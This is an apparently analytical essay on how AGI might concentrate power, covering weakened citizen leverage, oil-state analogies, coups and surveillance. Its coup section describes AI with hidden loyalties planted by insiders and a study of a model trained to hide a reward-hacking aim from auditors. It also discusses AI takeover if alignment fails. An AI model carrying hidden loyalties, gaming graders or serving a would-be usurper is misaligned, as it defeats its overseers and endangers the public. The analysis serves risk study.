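Military service and the vote were only loosely connected in Britain and Germany. Britain passed all three of its nineteenth-century Reform Acts without conscription. It introduced conscription in 1916 and gave all men the vote two years later. Germany gave the vote to all men over 25 in 1871, after a war in which its army relied on conscripts, but the elected parliament could not appoint ministers.

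Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, reviewed every democratisation since 1800 and concluded that theories in which rulers deliberately share power, whether to prevent revolution or to motivate soldiers, fit at most about a third of them. In the rest, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and blundered. This weakens the claim that democracy arose because rulers needed their citizens, but that need may still have contributed indirectly. A blunder matters only if other people can take advantage of it, and a ruler who needed nobody could probably survive more blunders.

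The decline of the mass army is the closest precedent for the way AGI might reduce governments' dependence on their citizens. Britain stopped conscripting in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer needed to draft. These cases show that rights can outlast one of the needs that helped create them. But both governments still relied on the same people for nearly all their work and most of their taxes, so the precedent is only a weak test of what would happen if AGI removed those needs too.

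### When wages shrink

AI could also remove the need for human work. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, through several waves of automation. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other jobs. AI that could do nearly all intellectual work could do many of those other jobs too. This change could happen without anyone planning it, because companies that kept people in roles that machines did better and more cheaply would lose business to companies that didn't. Strikes would also be less effective because employers could replace strikers with machines.

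Workers in the United States are getting a smaller share of output. Their pay came to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. It had been 63.9% in early 2000. These figures cover businesses outside farming, so they aren't comparable with the 60% of GDP. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series puts the share in the third quarter 1.6% below its level a year earlier. Compensation rose 2.6%, which left it flat or slightly down after inflation, according to an estimate by Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, cited in Shopifreaks' *Workers’ share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026).

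It is much less clear that AI caused the fall in labour's share of income. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) blamed automation for displacing workers. Daco thinks the productivity gains that widened the gap between pay and profits mostly predate AI, and points to a decade of earlier automation, slower hiring after companies overstaffed in the pandemic, and capital spending. The timing supports Daco's view, because labour's share was falling long before AI could do much office work. We would expect to see these data whether or not the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe had begun.

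Wages might also hold up because human work stays complementary to AI, meaning that machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. AGI as defined here covers only intellectual work, so electricians and nurses could become the bottleneck and earn more, at least until robots improve. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages also rise at first as automation spreads, but then collapse before machines can do everything. The argument is therefore hard to test early on, because rising wages are consistent with both lasting complementarity and a later collapse.

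A hypothetical country produces $1,000 billion a year, of which 60% goes to wages and 40% to profits. Its government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, so its revenue is Y × (0.3s + 0.2(1 − s)), where Y is output and s is the wage share. To show how a collapse in the wage share would affect the government's finances, this example lowers it to 10%, first with the same output and then with output doubled by AI.

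| $ billion a year | Before | Wages at 10%, same output | Wages at 10%, output doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 100 | 200 |
| Profits | 400 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 30 | 60 |
| Tax from profits | 80 | 180 | 360 |
| Total revenue | 260 | 210 | 420 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 14% | 14% |

With output doubled, the government is 62% richer, although its people earn a third of what they did. It also has less financial incentive to raise their wages. Suppose a training programme costs $6 billion a year and raises all wages by 5%. It used to bring in $9 billion of extra tax and now brings in $3 billion, so the government might still pay for it, but would no longer profit from it.

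The government would still depend on its largest taxpayers. If five AI companies earned half of all profits, they would supply 43% of its revenue, and it would have to worry about what their directors wanted.

A government could afford to support people whose pay had fallen. In the example, take-home pay falls from $420 billion to $140 billion. The government could make up the whole difference, and keep its old spending, by raising the tax on profits from 20% to about 27%, although companies might move abroad to avoid the increase. It is less certain that a government would keep paying people from whom it needed little.

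Kulveit and colleagues also argue that redistribution would give officials new power over everyone who received the money. A government that raises money from its citizens depends on their cooperation. Taxing AI to support people would solve poverty, but it would make them dependent on the government for their income.

Spreading ownership would avoid part of that. If people held shares in AI companies directly, their income would come from property they owned rather than from a benefit that a minister could cut. In the example, profits after tax come to $1,440 billion, more than three times what workers used to take home, so even a partial stake would help a great deal. Widely held shares would leave people better off than benefits would, but shareholders can't go on strike, so people wouldn't regain the bargaining power they had as workers. They would also depend on the courts to protect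 their shares.

### Oil states

Some governments already get most of their income from sources, usually oil, that depend little on most citizens' work. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Their rulers have less reason to educate people because they rely less on taxing what people earn. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI would put ordinary countries in the same position. Its title adapts the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

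According to *The Intelligence Curse*, one sign that the curse is taking hold would be ordinary countries coming to rely on AI companies for revenue as oil states rely on oil. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. By that standard, the curse would be far advanced in the country in the worked example, which gets 86% of its revenue from profits.

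However, oil states have turned out very differently from one another. Drago and Laine quote political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on their people when they fear being overthrown, as Oman's did, so here too a ruler seems to have provided for his people out of fear rather than need.

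Norway has remained democratic despite having an oil fund worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. This may be a general pattern. A study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not.

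That is moderately good news for today's democracies, though Norway is an easier case than AGI would be. About 70% of its government's revenue comes from something other than oil, and Norwegians still do the country's work. Norway is therefore evidence that good institutions can survive a windfall, but not that they would survive if the government no longer needed workers. Equatorial Guinea is equally weak evidence that democratic institutions would fail, because it was a dictatorship before it had much oil money.

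Drago and Laine expect the effects of AI to be worse than those of oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers such as Saudi Arabia's a reason to build other industries, and the oil business still needs some workers. They also doubt that Oman's route would remain possible, because a government with advanced AI could detect most threats before they became serious. This last point matters most, because fear of revolt explains much of the evidence about both votes and oil money.

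### Votes without bargaining power

Voters would keep substantial legal power even after losing their economic power. Most pensioners do no paid work and few could serve in an army, yet democracies spend huge sums on them, partly because they vote. Younger people may support this spending only because they expect to be pensioners one day. But if they had no jobs, they would have an even more direct interest in generous payments, and they would be a majority.

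People can lose legal power. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that a country never withdraws the vote once it has extended it. That is a reasonable simplification for explaining why people got the vote, but it leaves out the danger that matters here, which is that they could lose it. Their own paper describes such a case in France, where new restrictions in 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men soon after the country had introduced universal male suffrage.

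Kulveit and colleagues are more worried that people would keep the vote but have less influence through it. Politicians would rely on AI to recommend, write and interpret laws, until neither they nor the voters could follow what the government was doing. Cutting back civil liberties would also do the government less harm, because it would need less cooperation from citizens. Nobody would necessarily seize power in this scenario. Much of the power citizens lost might pass to AI systems that no one closely oversaw, in which case most people would be powerless without a small group having become powerful.

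An obvious objection is that people would notice they were losing power and stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Mass unemployment among people who can still vote seems likely to interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that a country that held back would fear falling behind its rivals.

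Citizens would have the most leverage early on, while governments still needed their work and taxes. But if wages rise before they collapse, people would see the least reason to use that leverage during this period.

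## Could a few people rule through machines in place of officials and soldiers?

Fear of revolt gives a government a reason to share power only if the government might fail to put the revolt down. So far, putting down a revolt has depended on officials, police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, stall, leak the plan or join a rival. No industrial-era ruler managed without such helpers. AI might do much of their work, and writers disagree about whether that would free a ruler from dependence or only change whom the ruler depends on.

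### Moscow in August 1991

On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials announced that they had taken over from Mikhail Gorbachev, whom they were holding at his holiday house in Crimea. The group included the head of the KGB and the ministers of defence and the interior, so on paper they commanded nearly every armed man in the country. They sent about 4,000 soldiers and several hundred tanks into Moscow. At the Russian republic's parliament building, its elected president, Boris Yeltsin, called for resistance, and tens of thousands of people came to protect the building.

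The plotters wanted to storm the building on the night of 20 August. Officers of Alpha, the KGB's special-forces unit, judged that an assault would kill many people and refused to carry it out. Some army commanders were in touch with Yeltsin's side by then, and a few tank crews had already joined it. The next day the defence minister pulled the troops out. Three civilians had died. The Soviet Union dissolved four months later.

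Much of this story comes from officers who had good reason, after the coup failed, to say they had refused orders. The plotters were also oddly hesitant. On the first morning, Alpha's men around Yeltsin's country house let him drive to Moscow because no order to arrest him came. But this hesitation is hard to separate from the refusals, because the plotters could not be sure who would obey them.

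The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win, because they don't want to fight each other. If that is right, doubt about which side would win may have done as much as conscience to stop the Moscow coup. Such doubt could not spread from unit to unit among machines with fixed instructions about whom to obey, so their commander would have less reason to hesitate.

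Fewer helpers would also make a plot easier to hide. If each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of giving it away, independently of the others, the chance that everyone keeps quiet is 90% for ten people, 37% for a hundred and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand. For a thousand people to keep the secret as reliably as ten, each would have to be about a hundred times less likely to talk. Real conspirators influence one another, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the steep drop may help explain why large coups usually depend on keeping most participants ignorant until the last moment.

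### Loyal or competent

Dictators fear betrayal, and the generals who win wars are also the ones best placed to start a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to prefer mediocre subordinates, whom Hannah Arendt called "crackpots and fools". As a result, their states govern badly and cope poorly with crises. This argument comes from *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026), which summarises a *Foreign Affairs* article by Gunitsky, a political scientist, and the security expert Bruce Schneier.

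Competent people may be less loyal because, as the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), a better-informed adviser is better at judging which plots will succeed. In a made-up example, an adviser who joins a plot gets 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, while one who stays loyal gets 50. Half of all plots have an 80% chance of success and half have a 10% chance. An adviser who can't tell them apart expects 45 from joining one, so he stays loyal. A shrewder adviser joins only the promising plots, from which he expects 80. The ruler has to pay the shrewder adviser more than 80 to keep him loyal, or hire the other one.

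A machine might resolve this dilemma for a ruler, because it could be very good at judging plots without having anything to gain from them. That would require solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI reliably do what the people controlling it intend. Otherwise, a highly capable AI adviser would be the kind of subordinate that dictators have avoided.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that AI more capable than people could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. In such a coup, AI does work that once needed many human supporters. The paper identifies three things that would make one more likely: AI loyal to a leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems. "Loyal" here means only that a system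 puts one person's instructions above everyone else's and above the law.

The most direct threat is AI systems that are loyal to a leader. In many democracies, soldiers swear to uphold a constitution and have a duty to refuse plainly criminal orders. A military AI would have no equivalent unless its makers built one in. If a government replaced its troops and civil servants with systems that simply followed the chain of command, whoever was in charge could expect illegal orders to be carried out just as legal ones are.

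Soldiers can help defeat a coup by refusing to cooperate, as French conscripts did in April 1961. Four retired generals had seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. De Gaulle told the army by radio to disobey them. Many conscripts who heard the speech on their transistor sets refused to cooperate with the generals, and the putsch collapsed within days. Drones set to obey the commander in Algiers would have stayed with the generals. Putting the drones under the president's control instead would have ended the putsch sooner, but they would also have obeyed de Gaulle if he had been the one breaking the law.

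Hidden loyalties would be most useful to the people who build AI. A company's leader, or an insider with enough access, could train a system to pass its tests and behave normally for its official owner while secretly favouring someone else. A government might then fill its army and ministries with systems loyal to an outsider. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and fewer human engineers would be in a position to notice.

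*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) provides some evidence on whether outsiders could detect a hidden loyalty. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, then asked four teams who did not know the aim to investigate. All three teams with access to the model's internal parameters and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model queries, failed. The aim was fairly harmless, to get high scores from an automated grader by exploiting its flaws, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether outsiders could find a loyalty that a skilled insider had worked hard to hide. It does suggest that a government buying AI as a finished service, with no view of how the company trained it, would be in a poor position to check.

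People with exclusive access to an AI system could use it to gain power without corrupting it. AI companies normally use new models internally before releasing them. If the newest model could plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than any human expert, the few people who controlled it would have the equivalent of a large, highly talented staff that nobody else could hire. They could build influence by ordinary means for some time before doing anything illegal, and they would have no large circle of accomplices who might object.

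How plausible this is depends partly on how quickly the machines could be deployed. Software can take over a ministry's paperwork fairly quickly, but building a robotic force large enough to hold a country would require factories and contracts, and would probably take years. During that time, legislators could ask whom the force would obey. Officers would have reason to ask too, since they would be training the machines that would replace them. But a government that thought its rival was automating faster might not want to wait for an answer.

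### Watching the watchers

Rulers who can't yet replace their officials can use AI to watch them, and China has tried this. Its Zero Trust system, according to Gunitsky, compared records from over 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for suspected embezzlement or nepotism. Unlike informants, it had no stake in the result. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, and Gunitsky thinks it probably worked too well for them to tolerate.

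Some counties may instead have dropped the system because it was not very useful. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2019 that it was a pilot in about 30 counties and cities, around 1% of the country's administrative area, and that it was bad at explaining why it had flagged somebody. Investigators can't do much with an unexplained suspicion. China's leaders also had other means, since the Communist Party's inspectors were then punishing more than half a million people a year.

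Zero Trust is decent evidence that local officials can get rid of one tool when the national leadership still needs them and doesn't much mind losing it. It is weaker evidence that they could resist a leader determined to monitor them, and it offers almost no evidence about what they could do against a leader who didn't need them.

Several governments say they intend to do without many of their officials. In 2025, Russia's minister for digital development told a Moscow forum that AI could replace half of the country's officials, or slightly more. According to Gunitsky, the United Arab Emirates' prime minister promised in 2026 that autonomous AI agents would do half of the federal government's work within two years. These are plans and predictions from people who have an interest in appearing modern, and half of an administration's operations could consist of routine tasks such as renewing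 permits.

Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state network RT, has said that some of its presenters are artificial, and that one of their merits is that police won't search their homes. An artificial presenter also won't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova, a producer at another Russian channel, did in March 2022 when she walked onto the live evening news with a sign against the war. Replacing someone like Ovsyannikova with a machine removes one person who might refuse, but the channel still has to employ someone to operate the artificial presenter.

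### The engineers' leverage

Gunitsky and Schneier base their main objection on that last point. AI systems need engineers to build, repair and retrain them, and the ruler usually can't tell whether the engineers are doing this honestly. A dictator who automates the bureaucracy therefore replaces a large group of unreliable people with a much smaller group that is harder to monitor. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guard that protected Rome's emperors and auctioned off the throne in 193.

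The engineers' power would come from controlling what the ruler sees. In June 2023, when the mercenary commander Yevgeny Prigozhin sent an armed column towards Moscow, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler might rely on software that sorts intercepted messages, camera footage and regional reports. Engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could bring the ruler down without attacking anyone, by making warnings late or incomplete. The Praetorian Guard got rid of Nero in a similar way, by abandoning him for a rival.

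Gunitsky's best evidence is how Russia treated its computer specialists after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. When they began to leave the country, the government offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, and it exempted their companies from taxes. When it mobilised reservists that autumn, it exempted IT workers. Gunitsky argues that a regime can't know in advance which few engineers it will need, so it has to keep them all happy.

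This shows that skilled people can get good terms from an authoritarian government, but not that they can get a say in how it governs. Russian programmers did not stop the war. The concessions may also have had nothing to do with surveillance systems, since Russia's banks and telephone networks needed programmers too. Stalin treated his experts much worse, though they were at least as scarce. His police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937 and had him design a bomber in a prison workshop alongside Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme.

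One difference helps Gunitsky and Schneier's case, though. Stalin could have Tupolev's bomber flown to see whether it worked, but a ruler has no such simple test for a warning system, because a suppressed alarm looks the same to the ruler as a day without threats. The usual remedy is to set up rival teams that check on each other, as dictators have long done with secret services. This would probably help, but it brings back some of the people the ruler was trying to get rid of.

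Many autocrats who wanted AI to replace their guards would have to get it from abroad, since few countries can build frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. OpenAI and Oracle, both American companies, are to operate the Emirates' largest AI data centre. Rulers have long used foreign guards. Byzantine emperors employed the Varangians, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid the company of Erik Prince, an American military contractor, half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to suppress internal revolts. Rulers like foreign guards because foreigners have little hope of taking the throne. But foreign suppliers of soldiers or AI may have to obey another government. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everybody until the controls ended on 30 June.

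Even if Gunitsky and Schneier are right, the engineers' leverage would protect the public much less than the soldiers' leverage did in Moscow. Conscripts and junior officers are numerous and come from the same families as the crowd in front of them, so their reluctance gives that crowd some protection. A few dozen engineers could bargain for themselves alone. When the Praetorians gained control of the succession, they sold it instead of restoring the republic. The engineers' leverage would therefore make a particular ruler less secure but leave power just as concentrated.

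The argument about hidden loyalties supports the same conclusion. Gunitsky and Schneier imagine engineers who degrade a ruler's systems, but an engineer might be able to take them over, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's account. A takeover would be more dangerous for both the ruler and the public.

### The last mile

Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI gives autocrats unprecedented power to see what people do, but that autocrats still need other people to enforce their orders. Somebody has to go to the house and make the arrest, and the people who do such work can shirk, defect or disobey.

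East Germany is an example of the gap between knowing about opposition and being able to suppress it. Its secret police were among the most thorough in history, and they knew about the Monday protests in Leipzig. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched there, facing about 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militia. The local commanders had no clear order from Berlin and serious doubts about their men, and they let the march go ahead. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Better information might not have helped the commanders, because they already knew where the crowd was.

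AI could still reduce the number of officers a government needs by identifying organisers early. A few officers might then be enough to detain them quietly, and the government could pay those few extremely well. This would work best against small groups. Once a crowd of 70,000 has formed, the government again needs thousands of people who will use force, or machines that will.

AGI alone doesn't supply those machines, because it covers only intellectual work. Lian's objection therefore depends on robotics. Armed drones already let a few people kill from a distance, which might be enough to terrorise a city. Policing a city is harder because it requires going into buildings, telling people apart and keeping some of them alive. Until robots can do that cheaply, a ruler with AGI would still need some helpers, though far fewer than Stalin did, and would depend more on each of them.

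### If AGI maintained itself

Gunitsky says that AI systems don't run themselves "at least for the foreseeable future", but mentions talking to a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that they soon would. Maintaining and retraining AI is intellectual work, so AGI could do the digital praetorians' job. If it did, the engineers would have leverage only until AGI arrived, and perhaps for a short period afterwards while rulers learned to trust it.

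The ruler would still depend on some people for physical work. Data centres need electricians and cooling technicians, and chips come from a long chain of factories. These workers could stop the system, as the Indian telegraph workers did in 1908, but they would find it much harder to mislead the ruler, because a power cut is easier to notice than a missing alert. They are also easier to replace, and robots might eventually do this work too.

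Even if the machines can maintain themselves, the ruler still has to trust something. A ruler who couldn't judge the engineers' work won't be able to judge the AI's work either, and will have no engineers to ask. Gunitsky's essay opens with a fable by Stanisław Lem about King Murdas, who fears treachery so much that he has himself turned into a machine that fills his whole capital, but his own dreams plot against him when he falls asleep.

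So the outcome depends on alignment, meaning whether AI reliably does what its controllers intend. If it doesn't, a would-be dictator who hands it the army and the ministries has made it easy for the AI to take over, and has removed the people who could have stopped it. If it does, the dictator no longer has to rely on officials and soldiers who might disobey. This is an uncomfortable conclusion for AI safety research, because the work that protects people from uncontrolled AI also makes AI more dependable for whoever controls it.

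The dependability of machines could also work against a coup. Developers already train AI models to refuse some requests, and they could train military and government systems to refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more consistently than frightened conscripts would. A ruler would then again depend on forces that could refuse to obey. But someone would have to decide which orders were unlawful and be able to stop a ruler from changing the training.

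Together, these arguments suggest that AGI could remove the need for obedient officials, provided it was aligned and maintained itself. The need for obedient soldiers would last longer, because replacing them also requires many capable robots.

### Estimates of the risk

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate appeared in November in the newsletter of Forethought, which also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, so it is not a second opinion from outside. It assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves the alignment problem.

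The 23% figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Someone who thought the first 70% likely, and the second 50% likely if the first happened, would put the chance of losing control of the future in this way at about 8% (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.23). Assuming alignment also excludes the possibility that the AI itself ends up in charge.

Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a country's leader. In the two likeliest, an autocracy gets ahead of the democracies in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy allies with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Britain's treatment of the East India Company and America's treatment of Standard Oil fit that reasoning. The reasoning would be weaker if the government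 had come to rely on the company's AI to monitor events and respond to them.

The figure is a judgment, as nonplus acknowledges, and the ranges around it are wide. It combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into parts can expose mistakes in reasoning, but it can't make up for the lack of data on how often superintelligence leads to dictatorship. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total. It attributes most of the danger to people who already command armies, whereas much public discussion focuses on technology executives.

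A much larger group of experts has rated a broader version of the risk, power centralisation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI over the following five years. They placed power centralisation among the five most severe. It was also one of five risks that they gave more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe even if governments and companies took pragmatic steps to reduce it.

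The two results measure different things. The Delphi experts were looking five years ahead, not to the end of the century, and they rated the harm that centralised power might do rather than whether a tiny group would control the future. On their scale, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. An AI monopoly that cost its customers more than $100 billion would therefore count as a catastrophe even if every government stayed in place. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent and that the percentages summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies.

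## Could a central authority know enough to direct and police a whole society?

A ruler whose machines obeyed every order would still have to know which orders to give. Industrial-era governments knew too little because they couldn't employ enough people to read and listen, and because much of what they needed to know was never written down. AI affects both problems, but the first much more clearly.

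### The Stasi

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, probably came closest to employing enough people to police a whole society. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time staff, according to BStU, the agency that opened its files to the public. By 1989 it also had about 189,000 informers, or one for about every 90 citizens, according to the Bundesarchiv's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*. Together, staff and informers made up roughly one in 57 of the country's about 16 million people.

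Some estimates are much higher. Foreign Affairs' *The Digital Dictators* (2020) cites accounts of 500,000 to two million informers. Part of the gap may come from counting everyone who ever informed. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, whose research produced the figure of 189,000 for 1989, counted 620,000 over East Germany's entire existence.

Few governments could afford to copy this. At the same ratios, China today would need about 8 million secret police and more than 16 million informers. AI makes the listening far cheaper. Foreign Affairs points out that nobody has to pay software to read text messages, though running the software does cost a little. People speak about 16,000 words a day, so 16 million people speak about 256 billion. If an AI model could read a million words for 15 cents, roughly what the cheapest commercial models charged in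 2025, reading all of it would cost about $38,000 a day, or $14 million a year. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost more, and a cheap model would miss a lot, as informers did. AI listening also wouldn't replace the Stasi informers who joined opposition groups and sabotaged them from inside.

### Hayek's knowledge problem

A government that read everything its people said might still not know enough to run their economy. In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a well-informed planning board could set prices and production targets for a whole country. Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could ever have the information needed to do this.

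Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he argued that it would lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and someone else knows that a certain machine is standing idle. This knowledge is soon out of date, and statistics can't convey it to a planner because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot has to make the decision.

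That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, which prices provide. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens this limit in two ways. It turns local knowledge into records that a head office can copy, and it lets the head office process far more information at once. A shopkeeper used to know best which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts in Arkansas can now work that out from till receipts.

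Their model can describe a chain of cafés. Each manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes. If that knowledge exists only in the manager's head, the chain does best when the manager owns the café, because a manager who could leave with a working business has more reason to learn. Head office would gain little from owning the ovens without knowing what to bake. Once AI has recorded the manager's knowledge, head office can own both the café and the knowledge, and can coordinate each café with the others. Central ownership is then sure to produce more if

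λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

where N is the number of cafés and K is the number that head office can keep track of. λ is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when head office directs the cafés together, and α is the fraction of its ordinary value that the effort keeps if the manager works alone.

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If head office can keep track of only 20 of them, central ownership is sure to win once coordination makes effort about six times as valuable. If AI lets head office keep track of all 100, 1.2 times is enough. These thresholds are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can also win below them.

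The evidence from business mostly fits, though much of it is older than modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to instruct each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. The four largest American retailers made less than 15% of retail sales in the 1970s and make over 40% today. Mergers and cheap imports also favoured large chains. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that these trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

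The weakest part of the argument is the step from a company to a country. Walmart plans inside a market. It knows what milk is worth because other companies buy and sell milk, and if it plans badly, its customers can shop elsewhere. A government that ran everything would have neither those prices nor competitors. So although Walmart is good evidence that one office can direct thousands of shops, it is weak evidence that one could direct an economy.

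Some knowledge may also be hard to record. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing know-how between employees' AI assistants, concedes that the assistants capture only traces of what people know but cannot state. They cannot capture bodily skill or knowledge that an organisation holds collectively. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add two other exceptions, rare situations with little data and decisions that must be made before a signal can reach the centre. They expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking part of the economy. That seems likely for rare situations, since AGI would by definition handle most of them as well as people do, but it is less obvious for skills that depend on having a body.

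Knowledge could also move outwards from the centre. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, points out that a franchise's headquarters also has much unwritten knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains. With AI, the owner of one restaurant could forecast demand as well as a chain does and might no longer need the chain. A town council might likewise need less help from a ministry. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this, but think central control will still prevail where local decisions depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb's scenario also requires the restaurant owner to have AI about as good as the chain's.

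Even if Hayek was right that a central authority cannot know enough to direct an economy, that limit may not protect people from a dictator. An authoritarian government can leave most prices to the market, as China's does, and use what it knows to find its opponents.

### Ten threats in a million people

Finding opponents is a different problem. A system that searches a population for them gives everyone a score, and somebody has to set the threshold above which a person counts as dangerous. Lowering it helps the police catch opponents they would otherwise miss, but they also punish more innocent people, who may then turn against the government. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this the autocrat's "calibration dilemma" and argues that better AI can't remove it.

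Their main reason is that serious opponents are rare. If ten people in a million are real threats, a test that is right 99% of the time about both threats and innocents will flag about ten threats and about 10,000 innocents, or 1% of the other 999,990 people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a real threat, and the police can't tell which one.

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is true of a single test with a fixed accuracy. But doctors face the same problem when they screen for rare diseases, and they deal with it by testing the positives again. The police could do that too:

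| Checks passed through | Real threats still flagged | Innocents still flagged if errors are independent | Innocents still flagged if one in ten looks guilty every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 1,090 |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 1,001 |

If the errors are independent, three checks leave the police with about eleven people, nearly all of them real threats. But if one in ten of the innocent people flagged at first is also flagged by every later check, about a thousand innocent people will remain no matter how many checks the police add.

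Real errors would often be of the second kind. Running the same model three times on the same phone records would mostly repeat the first mistake. Using different evidence, such as phone records, then private messages, then an interview, would help more. But a dissident's sister with no interest in politics will still have suspicious phone records, messages and visitors.

Follow-up checks used to take a lot of staff time because people had to do them. If each took an officer a week, the 10,000 false alarms would occupy about 200 officers for a year. A single scan of East Germany would have wrongly flagged 160,000 people and occupied more than 3,000 officers for a year. The Stasi, with a staff of 91,000, could have managed that, but not a scan that flagged 160,000 new people every week, which would have needed 160,000 officers. The calibration dilemma is therefore partly due to a shortage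 of investigators. AGI would largely end that shortage, because reading somebody's records and weighing the evidence is intellectual work, so the claim that better AI can't help is too strong.

A harder problem is that many people join a protest only when they see that others have joined, so there may be no intention for checks to detect beforehand. AI should be best at uncovering organised plots, which leave messages and payments behind, and worst at predicting crowds like the one in Leipzig in 1989.

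The dilemma also assumes that punishing innocent people harms the government, but whether it does depends on who those people are. In Xinjiang, police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which reportedly links identity cards to physical features and monitors for signs of unrest. Officials have sometimes acted on its uncertain results, according to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026). Most of the people affected belong to the Uyghur minority, whose anger poses little threat to the government in Beijing. A ruler who could put down any revolt with machines might treat the whole population this way.

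### China's health codes

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's covid controls. A phone app gave each person a code, usually green, yellow or red, that could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. The system put some people in quarantine by mistake and gave them no clear explanation or workable way to appeal.

In 2022 local officials in Henan province used the codes against protesters. Several rural banks had frozen deposits, and customers who planned to travel to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money found that their codes had turned red. The city later admitted that this had happened to 1,317 depositors, and it punished five officials. Depositors still protested there that July, and the protest ended in violence.

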